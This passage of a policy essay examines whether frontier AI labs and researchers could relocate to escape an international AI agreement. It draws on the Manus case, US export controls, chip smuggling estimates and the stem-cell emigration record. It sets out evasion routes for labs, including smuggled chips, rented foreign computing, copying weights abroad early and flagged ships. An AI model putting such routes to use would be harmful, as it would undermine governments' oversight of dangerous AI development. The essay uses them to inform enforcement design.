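China's order undid the sale of Manus but did not bring the company back to China. Manus kept serving users outside China, and in July it still expected to run its business from Singapore. China did gain influence over who owned the company, which may have been its main goal, since it was probably most worried about an American rival acquiring the technology. Members of an AI agreement would have a harder task, because they would want a lab's work to stop, and replacing its shareholders would not necessarily achieve that.

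China could hold Xiao and Ji because they came back when officials summoned them. Had they stayed in Singapore, an exit ban would have been useless, and Beijing would have needed Singapore's help or some other form of pressure. Founders who have watched this case may be less willing to return for talks. (China's general rules on travel, which affect many more people than these two, belong with the legal limits on researchers.)

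It is not clear why Meta gave way. The founders' absence must have made Manus less useful to it, and a company of Meta's size has other interests that China could harm. A lab that had cut every tie with its home country would leave that country fewer such means of pressure.

The order also came late, about nine months after the move to Singapore, when Meta had owned Manus for roughly four months. Yan reports that some observers thought the order largely symbolic because Meta already had the technology. Meta could remove Manus's software and data from its systems, but its engineers would still know what they had seen. A similar delay would matter far more under a halt, since a lab with enough chips could finish a banned training run within days.

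The punishment was fairly mild. Manus's annualised revenue rose from $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million in June, though 凤凰网 notes that Meta's advertising system contributed to the growth. In May, Yan had seen a real possibility that Manus would close because new investors would avoid it. The founders lost their place at Meta and, for a time at least, their freedom to travel, but they ended up running a larger company. In the earlier inequality, the case suggests that q, the chance that the home state acts, is high and that F, the penalty when it does, is moderate.

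Yan warns against generalising from the Manus case. Manus had allegedly moved intellectual property out of China without the proper approvals and then sold itself to a large American company. Many other AI and robotics companies with Chinese links have completed foreign mergers or share listings without trouble. TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein also moved their headquarters to Singapore, although people still think of them as Chinese. A company that moves quietly and avoids a politically sensitive buyer may still be left alone.

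Finally, China acted on its own behalf in the Manus case, and a treaty would not give every member China's power. A small member might have no domestic investors able and willing to pay $2 billion for a departed company, and its threats might not sway a firm like Meta. Enforcement looks more feasible if both the United States and China join, because most frontier labs began in one of the two. The White House protested about Manus because it was on the opposite side from China. If both governments wanted to stop a relocating lab, they would be more likely to support each other's claims.

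### Offshore holding companies

Many Chinese technology firms had a foreign legal seat long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. In a red-chip structure, a holding company in a place such as the Cayman Islands controls the mainland Chinese business through shares or contracts. Foreign investors buy shares in the holding company. This arrangement makes it easier to raise dollars and list abroad, while the staff and research can remain in China.

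Incorporating offshore gives a Chinese company little protection from the Chinese government, which can regulate the mainland business directly. Even so, Beijing has become less comfortable with the arrangement. In *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings*, Li (2026) reported in June that closer scrutiny of foreign capital was pushing more companies to dismantle their offshore structures.

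Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is the most prominent AI company known to be moving its legal seat. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from November that Moonshot plans to close its Cayman holding company. It would buy back the early investors' shares and have them reinvest the money in its main operating company in mainland China. Seyfferth's *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* (2026) also describes the change as preparation for a listing in Hong Kong. Moonshot was last valued at about $50 billion and hopes to raise up to $5 billion as early as the first quarter of 2027.

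The Manus order may have influenced Moonshot, but the listing is a sufficient reason because regulators and new shareholders want to know who controls the company and which legal entity owns the models. Moonshot remains open to foreign capital, since investors may still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland. The company would be harder to move, and the prospect of a listing seems to have achieved this without the Chinese government imposing an exit ban or a prohibition.

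Younger companies could do the opposite and build abroad from the start. O'Melveny advises buyers to assume that any AI venture with Chinese origins may remain within Beijing's reach, wherever it is now registered. Yan expects deals that give China no ground for jurisdiction in the first place. A founder who took both warnings seriously would register the company, hire staff and begin writing code outside China. China could still claim jurisdiction over the founder as a citizen, but it could no longer rely on the technology's origin, which seems to have mattered most in the Manus case. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if researchers began leaving while governments were still negotiating it.

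## Moving the chips and the money

A founder can keep code free of one country's claims by writing all of it abroad, but cannot easily obtain advanced AI chips that are free of American claims. Nearly all such chips depend on American designs, software or manufacturing equipment, and the United States claims a say over who may have them. This is a major part of Redwood Research's argument that frontier AI companies probably can't leave the United States if the government wants them to stay.

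### Redwood's argument

Redwood considers a company that moves to escape the American government's influence. The company would need chips and money that American officials could not reach. If it registered in Europe but rented data centres in Virginia, officials could order the owners of those data centres to cut it off.

Taking controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export, even if a company is only moving its own machines. The president can restrict exports without asking Congress. The president can also freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners, and a company could hardly set up abroad without such transactions. Violating either kind of restriction is a crime that can lead to prison.

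Redwood doubts that a company could evade these powers secretly. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions. Most of those chips are in large data centres that are easy to watch. Any American cloud provider, bank or shipping firm that helped would also be breaking the law.

If the company abandoned its American chips and tried to buy new ones, the US government could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any chip maker that supplied it. Nearly every major bank wants to do business in the United States and would probably refuse to serve the company, so even paying salaries would be difficult.

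Redwood also expects the government to use these powers. It compares a frontier lab's departure to the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It points out that stopping a company from leaving is legally easier than nationalising it, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress.

### The laws behind it

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will use it and what for. BIS can also put a company on a blacklist called the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it controlled items.

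BIS can change these rules quickly, in either direction. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January, the day it was published. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS now decides case by case, subject to conditions such as testing in the United States and checks on customers. The president's wide discretion therefore helps an agreement only while the president supports it.

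The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some goods made abroad. A chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under American law if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment and it is going to a destination or buyer the rule covers. *The Global Compute Cartel*, an essay by karimalmansour, an investor, contrasts this with investment treaties, under which a company can often gain legal protection by registering a subsidiary in the right country. Moving a chip designer's registration to Singapore would not help in the same way, because export controls apply to the technology wherever the company is registered.

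Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, shows how strong the rule is. In 2020 BIS extended it to chips made for Huawei, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, projects in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei had the Chinese government's support, and a relocated lab would probably do far worse.

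The law on model weights is less clear. Redwood writes that moving a lab's intellectual property would be illegal, but a commenter on its post doubted that any export restriction currently covers weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The government could probably restrict weights again within days, but a lab that copied its weights abroad before then might not have broken any export rule.

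The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Redwood thinks frontier AI outside American control would probably count as such a threat.

A freeze would hurt quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or over $100 million a day. Raising that much elsewhere would be hard. Another commenter on Redwood's post cites figures from Crunchbase, a business database, showing that venture capital investment in 2025 totaled $58 billion in Europe and $340 billion in the United States. At its current rate, Anthropic's computing bill for a year would use up about two-thirds of the European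 total.

### How many chips a lab would need

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. So Redwood is right to speak of millions for the largest labs. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. If they relocated, they could not ship chips that belong to Microsoft or Amazon and would have to find replacements.

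Redwood is less convincing on smuggling. A few thousand chips may be a typical deal, but some deals are clearly larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is slightly more than SpaceX's AI division had in total at the time. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, which Epoch estimates at about 80,000 chips.

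Those chips went to many buyers through dozens of dealers, in a country where reselling them is legal. A relocated lab would need a large number in one place, with enough electricity to run them, which would make it easier to find. But it would not need to replace all its chips, because about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving customers, and a lab in hiding would have few customers.

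Training alone would take even fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, suggests that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A smuggling operation as large as the alleged Supermicro scheme could supply that many. The lab would also want chips for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. With only enough chips for the final run, it would have to guess more about what to train. A lab could not accept that handicap while competing with OpenAI, but it might after escaping a halt, because its competitors would have stopped.

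### The supply chain as a barrier

Controlling new chips is easier than finding old ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a chain with very few suppliers at each step:

- Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 66% of the AI computing power in use.
- TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips for Nvidia and its rivals.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that the chips require.
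- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon.

A coalition that included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could stop most new chip supplies to a host state. Suppliers would lose little by refusing to sell to a relocated lab, since AI companies already want more chips than they can get. China would be the main alternative source. If it joined the agreement, no major supplier would remain outside. Otherwise, Huawei could sell to the lab, although Chinese companies are themselves short of chips.

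The barrier is slow to affect a lab that already has hardware. Epoch found that developers kept training frontier models on a leading chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release. Under a halt, the chips might stay useful for longer because nobody could lawfully train better models on newer ones. A lab with 50,000 smuggled chips and no prospect of getting more could still be dangerous for several years.

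Barnett warns that new chips would become much harder to track if the supply chain spread out. This could happen if a new manufacturing method did not need today's enormous factories, but Barnett thinks that is unlikely in the near term because such methods have historically taken decades to mature. Chips already sold seem to be the bigger problem, and some governments might stockpile them if they expected a ban.

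### Leaving slowly

A company could also leave in stages without shipping any chips, by letting its American leases run out and putting each new data centre abroad. One commenter on Redwood's post argued that over two years or more, the location of today's hardware hardly matters. Growth figures from Epoch AI support this, showing that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued for two years, the chips that exist today would make up about a sixth of the total.

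Labs already have ordinary reasons to build abroad. One speaker interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI, mentions faster construction, the risk of keeping all computing in one country, and American political opposition to data centres. Officials would find it hard to distinguish a company that is spreading its risks from one that is preparing to relocate.

Redwood replies that the government would notice and object. A Biden administration rule, since rescinded, required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Members of an agreement could adopt a similar rule, but they would have to do it early, because a limit on foreign data centres does little once they are running. Anthropic is also less free to go slowly than the growth figures suggest, because it cannot cancel most of its rental contracts.

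### Renting computing power abroad

Epoch's customs data suggest that about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up outside the two countries that would lead the agreement, with about 72% in the United States and 10% in China. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so other countries would have about 4 million, more than twice what OpenAI was using. By this rough calculation, a relocated lab that wanted 100,000 chips would need to rent only 2.5% of that supply.

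Who owns those chips matters as much as where they are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. An American cloud company must obey American law in its data centres in Malaysia or Sweden as well as at home. That obligation does not cover data centres that local companies or governments own.

For most of 2026, American law restricted selling advanced chips to China much more tightly than renting them out. Epoch noted in April that Chinese customers could generally use chips in other countries unless the customer was blacklisted or the use was banned. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* records that the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22. In June two members introduced another bill, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.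 One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that China was "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports that in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule limiting remote access from certain countries to advanced AI chips, after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) presents the rule as a restriction on China.

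A lab that moved to a friendly country would probably fall outside a rule of this kind until the government added that country or the lab itself. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company receives them. Members could write the same rule for labs that had left the agreement, and apply it to renting chips as well as buying them. They would then need cloud companies to identify their customers, which is difficult when a customer uses a front company.

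### Friendly hosts

The United States might hesitate to punish an ally for taking in a lab. Redwood doubts this, pointing out that Washington has pressed allies to enforce chip controls against China and comply with its sanctions on Iran. Redwood expects Washington to limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the lab's leaders and denying the lab particular services, such as American cloud computing.

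Several readers disagreed about how much the US government would tolerate. One pointed to Mistral, which hires from American labs and buys American chips without objection from Washington. Redwood's author replied that a few staff leaving is different from a mass departure, and that staff alone would not bring the weights, the money or enough chips. Another reader thought labs had nowhere to go, because any country rich enough to host one depends on the United States, China or the European Union.

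Some Gulf states have money and a growing number of American chips. Once chips are in a host state, export controls can stop spare parts and replacements, but they can't switch the machines off. The host's police decide who enters the data centre. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's future in AI, argues that foreign governments will hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. A small host would have much less of this protection, and it would still depend on the coalition for its next generation of chips.

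### What courts might do

Redwood's argument also assumes that judges would allow the president to act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Redwood considers the ruling a poor guide because tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a company's departure would be an outright restriction. That is probably right, since the act was written to block transactions. A lab could still argue that its wish to leave is a domestic dispute and not a foreign threat.

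The lab might do better by claiming that model weights fall under IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's orders against the video app TikTok. The exemption does not protect some items that export law controls for national security, so the government could try to defeat the claim by first restricting weights under the EAR.

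A lab would have much less room to challenge chip controls in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which the EAR now rest, shields most licensing decisions from the ordinary court review of government agencies. If the United States joined an agreement, Congress could also ban relocation directly by law, and the president would no longer need to stretch emergency powers to cover it. The risk that a court blocks the government's restrictions is greatest before then, when a company that expected an agreement might try to leave early.

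### A falling barrier

All of these controls rest on the assumption that training a dangerous model takes a lot of chips, but better algorithms and data steadily reduce the number. Suppose training a model of a given ability takes 100,000 chips today, and the computing power needed falls by a factor of three every year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so a training run of the same length would take about 1,200 chips.

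The MIRI draft relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which is close to this rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. The paper also looks at the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, and finds a 3.2-fold improvement a year after removing the effect of better hardware.

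Other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of ability on one scale, finds a central rate of 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×, and a rate of 9× for the most efficient models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rate of several times a year, possibly 10× or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets the highest figure by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of ability.

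The table applies four of these rates to the 100,000-chip run. The last column shows the time until a model that now needs 10^26 operations could be trained within MIRI's limit of 10^24. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Chips after two years | Chips after four years | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^24 |
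|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11,000 | 1,200 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2,800 | 77 | 2.6 |
| 9 times | 1,200 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 60 times | 28 | fewer than 1 | 1.1 |

The figures in the lower right of the table are hard to believe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason not to extend a yearly rate very far. It attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains were also much smaller for small training runs, perhaps only 20-fold over ten years at 10^16 operations, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for large runs. A lab with few chips might therefore benefit less than the table suggests, and progress could slow until someone finds another change as large as the transformer.

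Improvements in hardware, however, would reduce the number of chips needed. Epoch estimates that performance per chip grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued, about 190 of the newest chips could replace the 1,200 in the threefold case, although a lab outside the agreement would struggle to buy them.

The calculation matters more for a halt than for a joint project. A lab with 1,200 chips in four years' time would match today's models, but a joint project would be far ahead by then, because the computing power used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Under a halt, nobody would lawfully be ahead, and matching today's best models might be enough to pose a danger if they were already close to a dangerous level. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more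 than a few months. A host state that let researchers keep publishing better methods would also make it easier for everyone else to build such models.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

A lab might try to avoid host states by putting its chips at sea or in orbit. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 but later dropped the idea. Chinese companies have installed underwater data centres off Hainan and Shanghai. All of these were close to a coast, where the coastal state's law applies. On the high seas a ship comes under the law of the state whose flag it flies, so a lab could register one in a non-member, but that state would in effect be its host and might be unable to protect it. Orbital computing is at an earlier stage. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked regulators for permission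 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A lab would also need a rocket, and few countries can launch large ones. For now the sea is more practical, and it will become easier to use if fewer chips are needed. At about 1,000 watts each, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts before cooling, while 1,200 chips draw about 1.2 megawatts, which a ship's generators could supply.

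## Whether scientists move when their research is restricted: the stem-cell record

Members of an agreement could keep chips away from a relocated lab but would find it harder to keep researchers at home. Nobody knows how many would leave, because no government has yet banned frontier AI research. The best-measured comparison is research on human embryonic stem cells, which the United States restricted from 2001 to 2009 while several other countries encouraged it.

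Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's 200 or more cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged tissue. A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Extracting the cells normally destroys the embryo, which is why many people object to the research. The extracted cells keep dividing in a dish, and biologists call the descendants of one embryo's cells a cell line. Laboratories can send cell lines to one another, so a scientist can study the cells without handling an embryo.

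### What the United States restricted

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for embryonic stem-cell research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, so the policy limited funding but did not ban the research. It also released the first federal money for this research. The Clinton administration had invited grant applications but awarded none.

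The limit mattered because federal money pays for most academic biomedical research in the United States. Bush had spoken of more than sixty eligible lines, but only 21 had approval five years later (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). All 21 had been grown on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in patients. Congress voted to relax the policy in 2006, but Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

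Some states funded stem-cell research themselves. In November 2004 Californians voted by 59% to 41% for Proposition 71, a plan to spend $3 billion on it over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the money, and the state didn't award its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006.

### How far American research fell behind

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) separately counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but no government restricted RNA interference, so its history suggests how stem-cell research might have developed without the policy.

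Suppose, for example, that American groups at first wrote as many follow-up papers as foreign groups in both fields. If they later wrote 90 for every 100 foreign papers on RNA interference, but 54 for every 100 on stem cells, the policy would appear to have reduced their stem-cell output by 40%, from an expected 90 papers to 54.

American output was 35 to 40% below the expected level over the whole period, and most of the shortfall came early. Output was about 51% below in 2001 and 59% below in 2002 and 2003. The gap averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. Some of the damage was probably done before Bush's announcement. Furman and colleagues treat the uncertainty after the 2000 election as part of the shock, and in April 2001 officials cancelled a meeting to review the first grant applications.

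Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other American institutions did not. Rich universities could replace federal money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American papers with foreign coauthors fell behind only in 2001.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and compared the authors' countries with those in two unrestricted fields. They counted a paper by authors in several countries for each country.

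| Share of papers with authors in | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |

By these figures, the United States did as well in the restricted field as in the others. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) also found no decline in the American contribution over the decade.

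The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues added up papers over twelve years, and only 42 of their 1,847 appeared in the five years after the 1998 discovery, so a severe slump in those years hardly affects the total. They also describe an early American lag followed by a recovery, which is roughly what Furman and colleagues measured year by year. The methods differ too, and counting citations to 16 founding papers picks up follow-up work that a search for stem-cell papers would miss. The American policy seems to have delayed the field at home by a few years without permanently shrinking it.

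The restriction did more lasting damage to the work it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, conclude that the United States almost lost its competence in that speciality, though it did well in the field overall. Vakili and colleagues think the loss was modest and point out that such work made up less than a tenth of the papers.

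### What tighter rules did

The countries with tight rules are a closer parallel to an AI agreement, because many of them made some or all of the research illegal, whoever funded it. Their share of embryonic stem-cell papers was less than half their share of other stem-cell papers. The grouping is open to dispute, as Vakili and colleagues count Japan among the tight countries while Furman and colleagues list it among the permissive ones. Without Japan, the group would still have only about 7% of embryonic stem-cell papers, against 19% of other stem-cell papers.

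Germany is the most useful comparison with the United States. *International Stem Cell Collaboration* notes that Germany's rule, like the American one, depended on when a cell line was created. But Germany also banned the creation of new lines, so scientists could not use private money to get around the rule. German authors appeared on 4% of embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 8% of other stem-cell papers. Public attitudes to embryo research may explain part of that gap, but the contrast with the United States suggests that a ban suppresses domestic research much more than a funding limit does.

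This doesn't show how much of the German work was done abroad instead. The shares in the table add up to about 100%, so when the share of one group of countries falls, the other shares rise even if nobody outside that group does more research. Calculating leakage would require knowing how many papers the world would have produced without the restrictions.

### How many scientists left

In 2001 and 2002, many Americans feared that their best stem-cell scientists would leave for Britain, which allowed researchers to create and even clone embryos for medical research. The Daily Northwestern's *Stem cell scientists may look overseas* (2002) called this prospect a reverse "brain drain". The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. According to Levine, Pedersen decided to go before Bush announced his stem-cell policy, and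 blamed political uncertainty that threatened his research.

Few others seem to have followed. The addresses scientists gave on papers in the medical index MEDLINE show where American researchers moved from 1998 to 2008. Among those who changed city, embryonic stem-cell researchers were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists until 2002. In 2003 their odds of going abroad rose to roughly 1.5 times those of researchers who worked on other stem cells. The difference disappeared the next year, and by 2006 embryonic stem-cell researchers were less likely to go abroad than life scientists in general.

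Even the rise in 2003 may have been chance, because the same comparison shows a dip of similar size in 1999, before there was any policy. These are odds among people who moved, so they don't show how many people emigrated, but a mass departure would have been visible in them.

The researchers were more willing to move within the United States. Among those who moved from other states, the share choosing California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%. Researchers already in California also became less likely to leave. The vote for Proposition 71 seems to have attracted people before the state had paid out much money, although Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* reports that critics think California would probably have led the field anyway.

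A stem-cell scientist unhappy with the restrictions in Michigan could move to California and keep the same nationality, language and legal right to work. But if every member of an international agreement adopted the same limits on AI, the nearest permissive place would be a non-member country. Some people who would have been content to move within their own country might emigrate instead.

### Offers, intentions and moves

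Surveys from the time were more alarming than the record of actual moves. In autumn 2005 Levine surveyed stem-cell scientists at American universities and nonprofit institutes and received 365 usable responses. A second survey, of biomedical scientists in less controversial fields, received 1,029. About 34% of the heads of stem-cell laboratories thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of those in the other fields.

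California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes Levine's finding that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as heads of other laboratories to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year. An estimated 12% had both a foreign and a domestic offer. Nearly 34% of job offers to stem-cell scientists came from California, compared with 11% of offers to other researchers.

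A government that used surveys like these to predict emigration after an AI agreement would probably overestimate it. Scientists who leave an institution may stay in the country, and people who receive an offer often use it to negotiate better terms where they are. Only 35% of the stem-cell scientists replied to the survey, and those thinking of moving may have been more likely to answer. Levine also suspects that foreign-born scientists account for much of the interest in other countries among junior researchers.

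The surveys are more useful on what attracts scientists. When Levine asked laboratory heads for the single most important factor in a move, 37% chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new location, and only 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research. Junior scientists cared most about the prospect of a permanent post. Permissive state rules also strongly predicted where stem-cell scientists wanted to work, at least in the field's early years, according to *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (Levine, 2012).

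If AI researchers have similar priorities, the first few to emigrate would have a disproportionate effect, because each well-known arrival would make the host state more attractive to others. Members might do better to spend their money on keeping a few leading researchers than to spread it across the whole profession.

### Singapore's recruits

Singapore made the most deliberate attempt to benefit from American restrictions. It built Biopolis, a 500-million-dollar research centre meant to house more than 2,000 scientists, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Singapore hosts embryo stem cell meeting*. Its chief recruiter, Philip Yeo, called himself a "people snatcher" in Time's *Stem Cell Central*. Recruits typically received large five-year grants and, Yeo said in Progress Educational Trust's *Singapore draw for top stem cell researchers*, did not have to spend their time on grant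 applications.

The Americans who moved to Singapore included Edison Liu, formerly of the National Cancer Institute, and the married cancer researchers Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins. Viet-Studies' *Science in Singapore* links such moves to Bush's funding policy. But several of the star recruits were best known for cancer research, and others came from Britain, where the stem-cell rules were already permissive. One of the British recruits, Alan Colman, who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep, told Times Higher Education that Singapore was much more generous with money than Britain. Good funding probably mattered more to many recruits than escaping a restriction.

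Whether scientists emigrate can depend closely on the funding available at home. Copeland and Jenkins had considered Stanford University, where Proposition 71 might have supported their work, but the lawsuits were still blocking the money, according to California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers*. Two other recruits kept part-time posts at the University of California, San Diego, where they had worked before. A treaty that treated emigration as a single, final event would not account for researchers who keep a post at home.

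Singapore also had trouble keeping its leading scientists. Gawrylewski reported in *Singapore loses star stem cell scientist* that Colman stopped leading the country's stem-cell consortium and took a post at King's College London. Even so, researchers in Singapore appeared as authors on 4% of the world's embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 1% of papers in each of the two unrestricted fields. A small state can therefore become prominent in a restricted field, at least when the equipment is affordable.

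Permissive countries differ in which foreign scientists they attract. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found that Singapore appealed particularly to stem-cell scientists, whereas China appealed to American researchers in many fields, mainly those of Chinese origin.

### Where the work went instead

Restricted research can continue without anyone emigrating. In the stem-cell case, scientists at home found other funding, scientists collaborated across borders, and foreign scientists expanded their own programmes. All three seem to have mattered more than emigration, and an AI agreement would be more vulnerable to some of them than to others.

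The easiest response for scientists was to find other funding. American states provided $250 million for embryonic stem-cell research in 2007, nearly three times what the federal government spent on it in 2008. The recovery began around 2004, before the state money arrived, so private donors and foreign partners probably did more to start it. Other funding would not get around a halt on frontier AI, because the halt would forbid the training itself rather than just withdraw a subsidy. A wealthy donor could pay for an illegal project at home, but the people running it would risk arrest.

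Collaboration would be harder to stop. Almost 30% of American embryonic stem-cell papers had a foreign co-author. Vakili and colleagues found that from 2002 to 2010, American scientists in the field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. The ratio was only 1.5 in other stem-cell research and RNA interference. Americans could leave work they couldn't fund to a partner in Israel or Britain and do the rest at home. Materials crossed borders too, and a Singapore company sold vials of stem cells online for $6,000.

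An AI researcher could help a foreign lab in the same way, by suggesting experiments or fixing faults in a training run over a video call. The MIRI draft forbids such help anywhere in the world, which no American rule did for stem cells. But people breaking a treaty would hide their joint work, whereas stem-cell partners published theirs under their own names. Travel restrictions would not stop this help, since collaborators need not travel. A member that judged its success by how few researchers emigrated could miss most of the expertise reaching foreign labs.

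Foreign scientists also expanded their own research, partly because of the American policy. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which researchers and officials saw American reluctance as an opportunity for their countries. An AI agreement might similarly encourage non-members. A government that had ignored frontier AI because it could never catch up might try to compete once the leaders had stopped. Chip controls would be the main obstacle, and stem-cell research had no equivalent.

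Companies reacted as well. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) examined the whole cell-therapy industry, including treatments that used no embryonic cells. American companies began developing 26 new therapies in 2002 but only 10 in 2005, while the number from foreign companies rose from 5 to 24. The Americans were ahead again by 2006. These numbers are small, and they are not evidence that American firms moved, because the foreign projects came from foreign companies. But they suggest that an industry abroad can take the lead within about three years without any companies moving there.

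### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Embryonic stem-cell research was cheap. The entire US federal budget for it in 2005 was about $24 million, less than Anthropic has recently been spending on computing and infrastructure every six hours. A biologist who moved to Singapore could resume work in an ordinary well-equipped laboratory, but an AI researcher would need a host with thousands of scarce chips. That expense should reduce emigration unless someone has already built the data centre.

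Embryonic stem-cell researchers also had different careers from frontier AI researchers. Fewer than 3% of those in America worked for companies. Most were academics who wanted to publish and could move into neighbouring fields, such as adult or animal stem cells, without starting again. Frontier AI researchers mostly work for companies, which may keep their results secret and can offer far more money than a university. One employer could make an offer to a whole AI team, whereas professors usually move one at a time. But many AI researchers could switch to permitted work such as medical models, and the more attractive that work is, the fewer will want to leave.

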